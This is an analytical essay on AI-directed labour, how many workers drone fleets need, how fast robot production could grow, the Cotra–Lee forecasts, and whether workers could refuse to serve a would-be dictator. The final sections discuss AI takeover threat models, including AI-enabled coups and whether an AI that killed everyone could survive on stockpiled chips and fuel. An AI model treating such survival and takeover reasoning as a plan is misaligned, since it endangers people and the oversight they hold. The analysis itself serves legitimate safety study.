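The trial is a poor model of a worker directed by an AI through an earpiece. The participants had to think of their own questions, whereas an AI directing workers would watch them and speak up without being asked. The participants were also given goals without procedures, so they had to work out the method and choose the materials. A drone factory would already have a procedure, and its workers might repeat one step hundreds of times a day. The chatbots in the trial are also more than a year old now. But most participants were university students, and they had a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts. Factory workers recruited in a hurry might have none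 of these advantages.

### Step-by-step guidance

Trials of guided assembly are closer to factory work, though most are small and the tasks are short. Bellos, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents*, gave 12 people a headset through which an AI watched and instructed them as they made tea, prepared two snacks and applied a tourniquet. Their first attempts succeeded 70% of the time with the AI, 29% with paper instructions and 20% with only a brief description of the goal.

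Attempts guided by the AI took longer, at 187 seconds compared with 144 with paper instructions and 106 unaided. But if people had to start again after each failure, with the same odds every time, they would need about 4.4 minutes to succeed with the AI, 8.4 with paper instructions and 8.9 unaided.

Guidance seems to prevent mistakes more reliably than it saves time. In *Influences of Augmented Reality Assistance on Performance and Cognitive Loads*, 47 people did an assembly task with instructions either on a screen or overlaid on their view of the work. The overlay cut the average time from 160 seconds to 131 and the average number of mistakes from 1.78 to 0.29. The wearable assistant in *Snap, Segment, Deploy* (2025) cut assembly time from 542 seconds to 219, but the nine people who tried it had apparently just done the assembly without it, so some of the gain must come from practice.

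People who already know a job gain much less. *Comparing Human Factors for Augmented Reality Supported Single-User and Collaborative Repair Operations* tested 50 technical apprentices on the repair of an industrial robot. They regularly did similar repairs and were faster with paper instructions than with any of the augmented-reality systems. The gain also depends on how difficult the task is. In *A Neurophysiological Evaluation of Cognitive Load during Augmented Reality Interactions*, a headset shortened training on a demanding maintenance task from 28.8 minutes to 24.5 but made almost no difference on an easy one.

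In most of these trials, people had presumably written the instructions in advance. An AI that directs a stranger through a repair also has to detect what is going wrong, which is harder. *A Vision-Based Framework for Manual Assembly Verification and Adaptive Operator Assistance* (Delphin, Soraruf and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for one known task, assembling and dismantling a pneumatic piston. An overhead camera tracks the worker's hands, and the system recognises 11 kinds of part and tool and checks each step before moving to the next. When it misses a step, the worker has to advance the system manually. The researchers detected no difference in completion time or failed steps between full guidance and none, but with only eight participants they could easily have missed one.

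General-purpose models can fail at this too. In one case from *Omni-Life* (2026), a benchmark of real-time assistants, a user asked a model to watch the assembly of a toy vehicle and point out any mistake. The model commented on the alignment of the parts within the first second, then produced nothing when the user put the excavator arm on backwards. A worker who didn't know the product would take the silence to mean that all was well, though a single case doesn't show how often models miss such mistakes.

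Whether directed workers stay unskilled depends on the work. Gálvez and Lombardi (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve, some of them with an AI assistant. The assistant helped less educated people most, but differences between education levels remained when everyone worked without it. In the trial by Bellos and colleagues, after using the AI once, people succeeded in two thirds of their later attempts without it, though repetition explains part of that. Still, a person who has replaced the same motor a dozen times under instruction has probably learned to replace it, so the employer would depend on that person a little more than on an unskilled worker.

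### AI agents as employers

A few AI agents already hire people for physical work. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, runs a shop there and a café in Stockholm as experiments in AI management. According to Fortune (2026), an agent advertised for a barista for the café, screened the applicants, interviewed them by phone and made the offers. The agent at the shop hired two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs legally employs.

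The agents have been worse at managing than at recruiting. The café took more than $5,700 in its first weeks, but The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human* (2026) reported that less than $5,000 remained of a budget of over $21,000, with much of the money spent on setting up. Willison (2026) relays Andon Labs' account that the agent ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, it suggested the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. In this case the agent needed workers who had practical knowledge it lacked and who did more than follow instructions.

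KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports staff scheduling mistakes and large unnecessary orders at the San Francisco shop. According to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*, when Andon Labs asked the shop's agent to review an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, the agent suggested a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after further guidance.

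RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people for errands, claims a far larger workforce of more than 500,000 registered people, according to heise's *Rent a human*. But its founder reports monthly revenue of $20,000 on Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* page, or about four cents per registered person. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) found that software had posted 99 of the 303 tasks it examined. A reporter who looked for work on the site for two days earned nothing (Ars Technica, *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*, 2026). The registrations suggest that many people are willing to work for an AI, but the site is weak evidence that AI agents can organise much work for them.

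### If the experts disappeared

The chip industry is a much more serious example of the tacit-knowledge problem than the eggs. Lee thinks it might take decades to restart if all its staff vanished. In Cotra and Lee's interview, he explains that thousands of people in Taiwan each know something very specific, such as the settings one machine needs to avoid a particular problem.

But experts can overestimate how much of their skill is tacit. Hong and colleagues expected beginners to struggle to keep cells alive, because laboratory workers usually learn this from a mentor. More than half of the people who had only the internet managed it. Far more of them failed a later task that depended more on choosing the right materials, and the chatbots' recommendations for these were often wrong.

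Cotra's first reply, that companies will have trained AI systems on this knowledge beforehand, assumes that automating chip plants is profitable. Lee isn't sure it is, because he suspects that the plants have already automated most routine tasks and wouldn't run much faster without people. Cotra answers that the profit would come from building more plants, since AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make. The interviewer, Clara Collier, points out that the incentive is weaker for the obscure suppliers further up the chain. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over most of that work, as chatbots took over many kinds of writing at once.

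AI-directed labour could supply the training data, because the cameras used to guide the workers would also record them. But the recordings from a single plant would often miss rare faults. If a fault occurs on average once every five years at a plant, a year of recordings has less than a one-in-five chance of containing it. A year of recordings from 20 similar plants would contain it about four times on average, so a company or government with access to the whole industry would learn much more than one with a single plant.

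Cotra also replies that AIs could learn by trial and error. In Planned Obsolescence, she expects AI systems that have automated AI research to learn skills such as chipmaking from orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need. Needing less data would reduce the number of tries but wouldn't make each one faster. An advanced wafer spends roughly three months in the plant, so a fault that showed up only in the finished chips and took four tries in a row to fix would take about a year. The plant could shorten this by testing wafers part-way through and trying many settings at once, unless one fault hid the next.

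An AI that had killed everyone would have to restart chip production before its existing chips wore out, which would take five to seven years, or longer if it had stockpiled or rationed them. If the restart took decades, as Lee suggests, the AI wouldn't survive. Three or four years would be soon enough, and that seems possible with good records, though neither Lee nor Cotra offers evidence about the timing. A ruler who kept the chip engineers wouldn't face this deadline, but part of the workforce would then be highly skilled, even if many beginners worked under AI direction elsewhere.

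### A fleet of 100,000 drones

The headcount formula can show how small the workforce for one fleet might be. Suppose a builder keeps 100,000 drones in service and replaces half of them each year. Each new drone takes 5 hours of direct labour and 50 of upstream labour. Each one in service takes 50 hours of maintenance and 500 hours of operation a year, and a person works 2,000 hours. Then

[50,000 × (5 + 50) + 100,000 × (50 + 500)] / 2,000 = 28,875

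or about 28,900 people, of whom 25,000 operate the drones. If one person could supervise 20 drones at once, *r* would fall from 500 hours to 25 and the total to about 5,100.

These inputs are assumptions, but earlier sections give sourced values for some of them. Assembling a small drone takes about three hours. Based on the American durable-goods average, upstream labour would add about five hours for a drone that costs $500 and about 50 hours for one that costs $5,000. The US Army counts 1,736 productive hours in a working year. Waymo has about 23 moving cars for each remote assistant on duty, and at that ratio 500 flying hours would need about 22 operator hours.

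| Inputs | Building | Repair | Operation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed, one operator per drone | 1,375 | 2,500 | 25,000 | 28,900 |
| Assumed, one operator per 20 drones | 1,375 | 2,500 | 1,250 | 5,100 |
| Sourced where possible | 230 | 2,880 | 1,270 | 4,400 |

Repair accounts for two thirds of the people in the last row, and it is the only kind of labour for which I have found no sourced value. If each drone needed 10 hours of maintenance a year instead of 50, the total would be about 2,100 people. The sourced values also come from different kinds of machine. Many of the drones that take three hours to assemble fly only once, and Waymo's ratio is for cars, which can stop and wait for help. A drone that flies 500 hours a year would be sturdier and more expensive.

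AI direction might reduce all of these numbers if it made people work faster. However, the trials are stronger evidence that it would reduce beginners' mistakes than that it would save experienced workers time, so it would mainly change who could do the work.

The sum omits designers, managers, guards and the people who run the data centres behind the software. It also applies only to a builder that can buy parts. In the last row, suppliers' labour comes to only 144 full-time jobs because the suppliers serve many other customers. A builder cut off from them would need a complete supply chain of its own, and even the smallest one might employ many times more people than the fleet does.

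### How many places need somebody?

The formula also treats the fleet as if it were all in one place. Suppose instead that the drones are spread over separate bases, and that each base must always have a technician on site, which takes about five people per base. With 100 bases, this adds nothing to the headcount, because it takes about 500 people and repairs already occupy more than that. With 10,000 bases of ten drones each, it takes about 50,000 people, who would be idle most of the time.

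The spread of work across many sites also explains much of the gap between Cotra's and Lee's estimates, which are for a whole AI civilisation rather than one fleet. At five people per site, Cotra's thousands of people (say 5,000) could cover 1,000 sites, and Lee's tens of millions (say 20 million) could cover 4 million.

Both figures would change if workers could travel between sites. If each of the 4 million sites needed a person for one day a month, including the journey, one worker could look after about 20 sites, and 200,000 people could do the work of Lee's 20 million. This would work only for jobs that could wait. The sites would need spare machines and stocks of material to keep running between visits, and an emergency at a remote power station would need someone sooner.

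An AI civilisation might also need far fewer sites than the present economy, much of which exists to feed, house and entertain eight billion people. It could abandon most farms, shops and home internet connections, except those its remaining workers relied on. It could also concentrate its mines and factories in a few places, though this would mean using poorer ores or transporting materials further. Thousands of people would probably be enough only after a lot of this rebuilding. Lee's figure of tens of millions seems closer to the number needed by an AI that took over the existing economy, and it matches Cotra's own guess about how many people sustain today's AI systems.

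AI direction would help travelling workers most. Someone who visits a pump one day and a radio mast the next can't be an expert on every machine along the route, but could get instructions for all of them through the same earpiece.

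## How fast could automated production grow while it still needs people?

A workforce that is large enough for this year's output can still hold back next year's. If each drone takes *h* hours of human work, and people can supply *L* hours a year, then

yearly output ≤ L / h

With a fixed workforce, output can double every year only if the labour in each drone halves every year. By the earlier estimates, a $500 quadcopter takes about eight hours of labour, three in assembly and five at suppliers. Making 7 million a year therefore takes 56 million hours, or about 32,000 people. The same workforce could make 14 million a year only if *h* fell to four hours, and 700 million only if it fell to about five minutes.

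The other way to grow is to hire, which works only while an industry is small compared with the population it hires from. Ukraine expects to make 7 million drones in 2026, up from 2 million in 2024, which is a doubling every 13 months. If it kept up that pace for ten more doublings and each drone still took three hours to assemble, it would need about 12 million assemblers by 2037.

### The last 1% of the work

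Automation lowers *h*, but not below the hours that machines can't take over. If people must still do 1% of the original labour, *h* can't fall below a hundredth of its starting value, and the same workforce can raise output at most a hundredfold. Binder makes the same calculation with one task in 20 left to people, which allows twentyfold growth before production needs more workers.

This assumes that the people machines replace can do the work that remains. Many of them can work in mines and warehouses, but a former drone assembler may not be able to find faults in a chip plant without good instructions from an AI.

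Computer designers know this limit as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used it in the 1960s to show how little a program gains from extra processors if part of it has to run one step at a time. Applied to labour, it says

growth in output per worker = 1 / [(1 − p) + p / s]

Here *p* is the share of work that machines take over, and *s* is the number of hours they work for each hour people spend looking after them. The table shows by what factor output could rise with the same number of people.

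| Share automated | s = 10 | s = 50 | Machines need no people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| 99% | 9 | 34 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 48 | 1,000 |

The hundredfold limit therefore applies only to machines that need no human attention. At their present speed and with a 98% success rate, the Kuavo robots at ZhaoFeng would have an *s* of about 12. Raising automation from 90% to 99.9% with such robots would only about double output per worker, while making the robots more reliable would raise it much further.

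A hundredfold rise is between six and seven doublings, so an industry that doubled every year would reach the limit in less than seven years. After that, it could keep doubling every year only if the human work still needed per unit of output halved every year. Binder expects AI to have worked out how to do the final tasks by then.

Self-driving cars give some idea of how quickly the share of work that machines can't handle can shrink. In Cotra and Lee's interview, Lee recalls that Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and that nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. If Waymo took the whole ten years to make that hundredfold cut in errors, its error rate halved about every 18 months. That would be fast enough for very rapid growth, but Waymo spent those years and a great deal of money on a single task.

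### Weak links

Economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) reach more pessimistic numbers from a similar idea in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. They call a task a "weak link" when a shortage of it holds back everything else. For example, four extra motors don't make up for a drone's missing battery. In their model, a number called σ measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. They set it to 0.3, on a scale where 0 means no kind of work can replace another and 1 or above means no task is essential.

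Suppose machines did 95% of tasks with unlimited productivity and people did the other 5%. Output would then rise by a factor of

20^(σ / (1 − σ))

which is only 3.6 when σ is 0.3. By the same method, automating a third of the economy without limit, roughly the share that goes to people who could work remotely, would raise output by less than 20%.

These gains are far below Binder's twentyfold, mainly because the formula keeps the amount of work on the remaining tasks fixed. If everyone freed by automation moved to the last 5% of tasks and did them equally well, those tasks would get 20 times as much labour, and output would rise another 20-fold, to 72 times the original. This exceeds Binder's figure because at σ = 0.3 a huge surplus of automated work can make up for a little of the missing human work. The gain could therefore range from under fourfold to more than seventyfold, depending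 on whether people can change jobs.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth. If automation continues as it has in American business since 1950, yearly growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so the model is no longer useful at that point. The simulations are preliminary and rest partly on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks firms automated in which year. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, also concludes that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of the weak links.

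But these models cover the whole economy, including everything people buy for themselves. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may stay human for decades include running a kindergarten, playing professional sport and rewiring a renovated building. Of these, only the rewiring would hold up a drone factory. Binder similarly argues that an industry of machines making machines doesn't need doctors, lawyers or babysitters. A ruler who cared only about drones and robots would face fewer weak links than a country that wanted to be rich, although mines, power lines and chip plants still have many.

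### How long would machines take to double?

Besides the need for people, growth is limited by the time machines take to make more machines. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how quickly robots and other productive machinery could double if AI controlled them and no human labour was needed. Their two methods both give a doubling time of about a year.

One method compares what factories are worth with what they produce:

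doubling time = value of the machinery and buildings / value they add in a year

Value added is what a factory's output sells for minus what it paid for parts and materials. For American manufacturing in 2022, the figures are 5.4 and 2.6, which gives about two years. (Their note prints this ratio and the next one upside down, though it works them out correctly. It also gives the totals in billions of dollars. They must be trillions, but this doesn't affect the ratio.)

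The existing factories need two years to produce output worth as much as they are. If new factories started work as soon as they were finished, the stock of factories would double in about 17 months. If a tenth of the stock also wore out each year, doubling would take about 22 months.

Davidson and Hadshar then adjust their two-year estimate. Building a complex factory often takes more than a year, which makes the estimate too low. They also leave out human workers' wages, roughly half of the cost, but expect robots to be cheaper and to work through the night. They think AI management could get two to four times as much out of the same machinery. That brings the estimate down to a year or less.

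The last step contributes most to the estimate and is the least certain. AI can probably increase the output of a badly run workshop, but chip plants, refineries and steelworks already run day and night with close attention from engineers, and much of industry's capital is in plants like these. The ratio also includes makers of food and medicines, whose machinery can't build robots, and excludes the power stations and mines that factories depend on.

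The other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar multiply this by three because a robot could work around the clock, and by two because AI direction would make it as productive as the best human workers. At $240,000 a year, a robot that costs $100,000 would pay for itself in five months. In Binder's version, a $30,000 robot that replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

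Five months is too short, because the price of a robot covers only a small part of the factory that made it. Suppose that $20,000 of the $100,000 pays for the use of a factory that lasts ten years. A builder that wants to double its robots in *T* years needs new factories, and has to earn back their whole cost within *T*. This part of the price is then 10/T times as high. The robots break even when

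240,000 × T = 80,000 + 20,000 × 10 / T

which gives a *T* of 1.1 years. If the whole $100,000 were factory costs, *T* would be 2.0 years. Davidson and Hadshar also arrive at one to two years, partly because doubling in five months would mean putting up factories in weeks. They then reduce this to a year or less, on the assumption that up to half of a robot's price pays for human thinking that AI would do almost for free.

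These estimated earnings are much too high for today's robots. UBTech's Walker S2 was 30–50% as productive as a person in early 2026, while the estimate assumes a robot twice as productive as a person. At 40%, a robot working around the clock would earn $48,000 a year and take about two years to repay $100,000, not counting the cost of new factories. If robots became common, wages would fall, so a calculation based on current wages would soon be out of date.

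Binder uses the input-output tables instead of wages. He calculates the fastest rate at which all 402 American industries could grow together, with each one making enough to supply the others' present needs and their growth. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate this rate. Binder finds that output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years once construction delays are included. If the economy reinvested only half of its output and people consumed the rest, doubling would take 20 months.

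Growth would be slower at first. Binder calculates that if human-level AI arrived today, electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again, because power stations need so much capital.

All of these estimates describe an industry that no longer needs human labour. Until then, growth is limited by machinery or labour, whichever is scarcer. If people still did 5% of the work and machinery doubled every year, machinery would be the limit for a little over four years. After that, growth would depend on how fast the 5% shrank.

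### Learning by making more

Growth could also speed up as robots become cheaper to make. In many industries, the cost of a product falls by a similar percentage each time producers double their total output to date, a pattern called an experience curve. If robots cost half as much to make, the same factories could make twice as many, and the growth rate would double. Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates of how many doublings of total output it takes to halve the cost.

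| Sector | Doublings of production that halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots, according to ARK Invest | 1 |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 |
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 |

ARK Invest, an investment firm, doesn't publish the data behind its robot figure. Davidson and Hadshar settle on one to five doublings for each halving of costs. If the doubling time starts at one year, growing a thousandfold takes ten years without any learning, nearly six years if costs halve every five doublings, and two years if they halve every doubling.

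The curves give doubling times of less than a day if extended far enough. Davidson and Hadshar prefer to base their limit on biology. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so they think machines may eventually be able to double in days or weeks.

Learning helps much less while production needs people. Suppose hours of human labour per robot follow the curve for the whole economy, halving after every three doublings of total production. The total number of robots a fixed workforce has made then has to grow eightfold before its yearly output doubles. If it has made one year's worth so far, its yearly output will take four and a half years to double and another 18 to double again. Growth would slow down, unlike in Davidson and Hadshar's calculation. To keep doubling output at a steady pace, the same workforce would have to halve its hours per robot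 with every doubling of total production, which is the optimistic end of their range. Otherwise, steady growth would require labour savings from something besides practice, such as better AI.

### How fast robots are multiplying now

Actual growth has been far slower than any of these estimates. Davidson and Hadshar wrote in 2025 that the most recent doubling of the world's robots had taken six years. The number of industrial robots more than doubled in seven years, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026).

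Robotics is growing faster in China than in the rest of the world. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that factories there installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, nearly three fifths of the world total. 72news.ru's *В Китае производство промышленных роботов выросло на 26%* (2026) reports that Chinese production of these robots rose by 29.1% in the first three quarters of 2026. The International Federation of Robotics' *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026) gives a separate count for delivery robots, cleaning robots and other professional service robots.

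| Measure | Growth in a year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots in use, worldwide, 2025 | 9% | 8 years |
| Industrial robots installed, worldwide, 2025 | 11% | 6.6 years |
| Industrial robots installed, China, 2025 | 20% | 3.8 years |
| Professional service robots shipped, worldwide, 2025 | 24% | 3.2 years |
| Industrial robots made in China, January to September 2026 | 29.1% | 2.7 years |

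Chinese growth may be slowing slightly. Global Times' *China’s economy generally stable in October, powered by innovation, industrial upgrading* (2026) gives 26% for October, which would mean doubling in three years. (72news.ru applies the 26% to the first ten months together, but the average could have dropped that far only if October's output had fallen.)

The number of robots in use grows more slowly than production partly because old robots wear out. Factories installed about 600,000 robots in 2025, but the number in use rose by only about 410,000, so nearly a third of the new robots replaced old ones.

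The industry doesn't expect robot installations to accelerate suddenly. The International Federation of Robotics forecasts that factories will install 655,000 industrial robots in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. Even if factories scrapped none before then, they would have about 8 million at the end of 2029, well short of double today's number. Xinhua reports that the federation expects the Chinese market to grow by 5–10% a year.

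Production of humanoid robots is growing much faster, though it started from a very small base and governments are among the main buyers. China alone may build 100,000 in 2026, five times as many as were shipped worldwide in 2025.

Nobody is trying to make robots multiply as fast as possible, so the slow growth of ordinary robots doesn't refute Binder or Davidson and Hadshar. Binder notes that Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would be pointless without workers to staff them, but investors would have a reason to build if AI could staff them. Still, no large industrial economy has ever grown at anything like the rate needed to double in a year, so the one-year doubling time rests on calculation.

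### From a prototype to 100 million robots

Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid prototype with all of a person's abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots. Going from a thousand robots to 100 million takes about 17 doublings, and reaching a billion takes about 20, so the number would have to double every 6 to 14 months. This is close to Davidson and Hadshar's growth rate. Lee mainly doubts that the growth can start soon, because he doesn't think anyone is close to having that prototype.

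Lee gives reasons why each step could be slow. Waymo's self-driving software works, but he thinks it will take years before most taxis are driverless, because Waymo has to build factories and get regulatory approval. Robots that keep breaking down also aren't worth mass-producing, however cheaply a factory can make them.

On permits, Cotra replies that the AI industry sells little that regulators must approve before use, and that its companies like new technology. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay automation there by more than a couple of years once machines could do the work. If a supplier was slow to automate, an AI company could try to take over that part of the business. This is convincing for data centres and chip design, but less so for mines and power stations, which need the same permits whoever owns them. Binder adds that if one American state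 banned the robots, builders would move to another. A dictator could waive the permits.

Converting existing factories could also help robot production grow faster at first. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in September 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo said that a company with superintelligent AI would probably buy car factories, or partner with their owners, and convert them to make humanoid, mining and construction robots. Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, argues that robots need much the same components and materials as cars.

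The world makes roughly 90 million vehicles a year. If a robot took up as much factory capacity as a car, converting 1% of that capacity would yield 900,000 robots a year, nine times what China may build in 2026. This would save about three years of doubling. The plants would also come with trained workers, so *L* would rise too.

But converting car factories to build robots gives only a one-time increase in output, and it doesn't shorten the doubling time afterwards. It may also be harder than the shared materials suggest. Suppliers do most of the work of making a car, and few of them make the dozens of small, precise motorised joints that a humanoid needs. An assembly plant could be ready to build robots long before the joints arrived.

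Kokotajlo thinks wartime urgency would speed everything up. He points out that the computing power AI companies use for training has been growing about threefold a year even without a war. At first, he says, the AI would pay millions of people to build factories and would coach them by phone, as in the AI-directed labour described in the last section.

Urgency helped Ukraine's drone makers raise their output several thousandfold in two years, but they mostly expanded assembly, the last and easiest step, and bought many of their parts from an established Chinese industry. AI companies likewise buy chips from TSMC's existing plants. Any small industry can grow quickly by buying from a larger one, but a whole industrial base has no larger supplier, so these examples are weak evidence of how fast it could double.

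Very small machines might avoid most of these problems. Davidson and Hadshar note that small things generally take less time to build, and they expect nanotechnology (machines that work on the scale of atoms) to follow robot factories. Kokotajlo points out that grass doubles in weeks and algae in hours, with little more than sunlight and water. Cotra thinks superintelligent AI might even skip the robots by directing laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves.

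Such machines would not need car plants or repair crews. Grass copies itself quickly, so fast copying is physically possible, but grass only makes more grass, and an AI needs chips. Davidson and Hadshar say the small machines would have to be complex enough to build all the other machines. Nobody has built small machines like this, and Lee suspects that inventing them could take decades, even with very capable AI.

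### Ten years or fifty

In January 2026 Cotra wrote that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten, by early 2036. Lee says 20 years is the earliest that sounds plausible to him, and he puts the chance of it happening by then below 10%. His median is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Much of the gap comes from disagreement over whether mass production of suitable robots has already begun. Cotra suspects that today's humanoids mainly need better software. If she is right, growth starts with the 100,000 that China may build in 2026. If production then doubled every year, there would be more than 6 million humanoids by the end of 2031, enough for the "millions of bodies" she thinks an AI civilisation would need, and production would reach 100 million a year in 2036. If Lee is right that the bodies are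 inadequate too, growth starts later and from a much smaller number. For example, if a good enough prototype appeared in 2036 and a thousand robots existed that year, there would be 100 million of them in about 2053 at the same growth rate.

They also disagree about the last few per cent of the work. Lee expects companies to automate 95–99% of a job with specialised machines, hire a person for the rest, and then expand the operation. Output could still rise 20 to 100 times, by the formula at the start of this section. Lee's view therefore allows for enormous drone and robot factories, and even an industrial boom, but not for AI that can do without people. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the remaining tasks too.

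Third, they disagree about how quickly AI far more intelligent than people could invent radically new technology. Cotra can't rule out the route through tiny machines, and some of her probability comes from it. Someone who agreed with Lee about robots but with Cotra about inventions might still expect self-sufficient AI fairly soon.

Cotra said she would move her forecast for the robot route to a later date if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next few years. Lee said a rapid rise in the number of humanoids would be a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots weren't very good. The number is now rising rapidly, but most of the machines are in laboratories, showrooms and training centres. Lee also wants to see running and repair costs, but manufacturers have published almost nothing about them.

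## Could the workers who are still needed refuse?

As long as automated systems need workers, those workers could refuse to work. A dictator can't arrest protesters, pay the army and keep power stations running alone. If enough of the people who do these jobs refuse, the dictator loses power. Some writers therefore see every job that machines can't do as a safeguard against tyranny.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) from the premise that even dictators need soldiers to use force, civil servants to run the government and a large workforce to run the economy. If AI did these jobs, a very small group, or even one person, could seize power without winning anyone else's support. They worry about AI systems that obey only one leader, systems with loyalties that their makers have hidden, and a few people having sole access to the most capable AI.

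Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, according to Fortune (2026). He thinks autocracies can be only so cruel at present because they need people to carry out orders, and there are limits to what many people will do. One of his main fears is a drone army that a handful of people could operate without anyone else's cooperation. He also thinks democracy depends on the economy's need for the whole population, and that citizens might lose their influence if that need disappeared.

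Amodei's two points concern different workers. Even if people still make every motor, software that flies the drones removes the pilots, who might have refused to attack a crowd. Motor makers could be needed for decades longer than pilots, but their refusal to work would protect the crowd only if it took effect before the attack.

### Germany, March 1920

Workers have defeated a seizure of power at least once. On 13 March 1920 a naval brigade of 5,000 to 6,000 men marched into Berlin, and Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing civil servant, declared himself chancellor. The defence minister had asked his senior officers to protect the government, but all but two refused to fire on the rebels. The cabinet fled, and its Social Democratic members called a general strike.

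Up to 12 million people, about a fifth of the population, stopped work. By 15 March Berlin had no electricity, gas or water, and the central bank was refusing to pay the rebels, according to German History in Documents and Images, an online archive. Ministry officials ignored the rebels' orders. Kapp's side promised new elections and threatened strikers with death, but neither brought people back to work, and the coup collapsed on 17 March.

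The soldiers could see what was happening better than anyone, yet the army did nothing to stop Kapp's coup. Its officers helped him by refusing to shoot. People who are free to refuse an order may use that freedom against an elected government.

Other strikes of the period failed. Troops crushed a general strike in Berlin in March 1919, and at least 1,200 people died. In October 1920 most of Romania's 400,000 industrial workers stopped work for about a week, until the government sent in the army. Some German strikes continued after Kapp had gone, and troops suppressed them, according to German History in Documents and Images. These governments had enough soldiers willing to act, whereas Kapp had one brigade and a few other units, and his commanders soon deserted his military chief.

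With AI, Kapp would have needed fewer people. Office work is among the easiest to automate, so software might have replaced the ministry officials, and perhaps the bank clerks if he had controlled the bank's computers. He would still have needed people at the gasworks and the power stations.

### Who knows what the work is for?

A police officer who has to drag someone out of a house knows what the order means, and so does a drone pilot who sees the target through the camera. But fewer people are in that position as software takes over the controls and one operator supervises many drones. A supervisor who only approves a list of targets may also see much less of what happens to those targets.

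Workers who make magnets don't know where each one will go, so to stop a particular army's drones they would have to stop making magnets for everyone. Ukraine's 7 million drones a year would need about 140 tonnes of magnets, by the earlier estimate, and a large plant makes far more than that for cars, wind turbines and other products. Even if the workers stopped, dealers might supply the army from magnets already in the warehouse.

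Workers closer to the finished product can still be misled. Alabuga's foreign recruits presumably worked out what they were building once they saw it, but by then they were far from home and had handed over their passports.

Engineers usually know more than assemblers about what they are making, and are harder to replace. They can also refuse without saying so. A manager can count how many drones an assembler finishes in a day, but may not be able to tell whether an engineer has spent a week on a difficult fault or only pretended to. A capable AI could probably tell more often, which would make it harder for engineers to refuse in this way.

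Assemblers are in an even weaker position to refuse when an AI directs their work. The camera the AI uses to guide them also shows when someone slows down or stops, and the AI can give a replacement the same instructions.

### Getting round a refusal

A small workforce is cheaper to buy off than a large one. The last estimate was 4,400 people for a fleet of 100,000 drones. Paying each of them $200,000 a year would cost $880 million, a small sum for most governments. Giving 12 million strikers an extra $10,000 each would cost $120 billion.

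Guarding them would also be easy. With one guard on duty for every 50 workers, 4,400 workers would need about 440 guards to cover all hours. The guards could refuse too, so the ruler would have to pay them well or use machines. But 4,400 people can organise more easily than 12 million, especially if they work in the same place and know how much the ruler depends on them.

Some rulers could buy parts abroad instead of relying on workers at home to make them. Foreign workers have little reason to strike against a government they may know little about. The exporting countries might impose sanctions, but smugglers could replace some of the lost supply.

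Stockpiles reduce the power of workers at home and abroad to refuse. Enough magnets to build 7 million drones a year for five years would weigh 700 tonnes, or about 30 lorry loads. Amodei suggests that AI companies publicly promise not to privately build or stockpile military hardware. He suggests this for accountability, but such a promise would also preserve some of their workers' power to refuse.

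Strikers can also hold out only as long as they have food. Kapp's opponents needed to last only a few days. But if a ruler had three months of spare parts and controlled the food supply, most people would have to go back to work before the machines stopped.

### Would an AI keep the people it needs?

*A TAI Which Kills All Humans Might Also Doom Itself*, from AI Impacts, applies the argument to transformative AI (TAI). In this version, an AI that killed everyone would lose the workers it needs even if none of them went on strike, so an AI with long-term goals has a reason to keep people alive.

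AI Impacts argues that even a very capable AI would have to test the whole supply chain to be sure it could do everything itself, and that people would notice an AI making chips or running its own power grid far more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals.

The workers would notice, but they might not be alarmed. Cotra expects AI companies, chip plants and their suppliers to race to automate their own work as soon as AI can do it, because that would be faster and cheaper. The AI's tests would then happen in public, and investors would pay for them. Safety researchers might think it obviously dangerous to ask an AI to show that it could rebuild itself, even as businesses asked for the same thing one factory at a time.

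Another reply is that an AI could kill everyone before it had a complete supply chain, as long as it had enough stock and robots to survive until it had built one. Much of what people now use would be available to it. If data centres took a twentieth of a region's electricity and every other customer disappeared, fuel that would now last 60 days could in principle last more than three years. Chips that wear out after five years of use could last 25 years if the AI ran a fifth of them at a time and the spares didn't age in storage.

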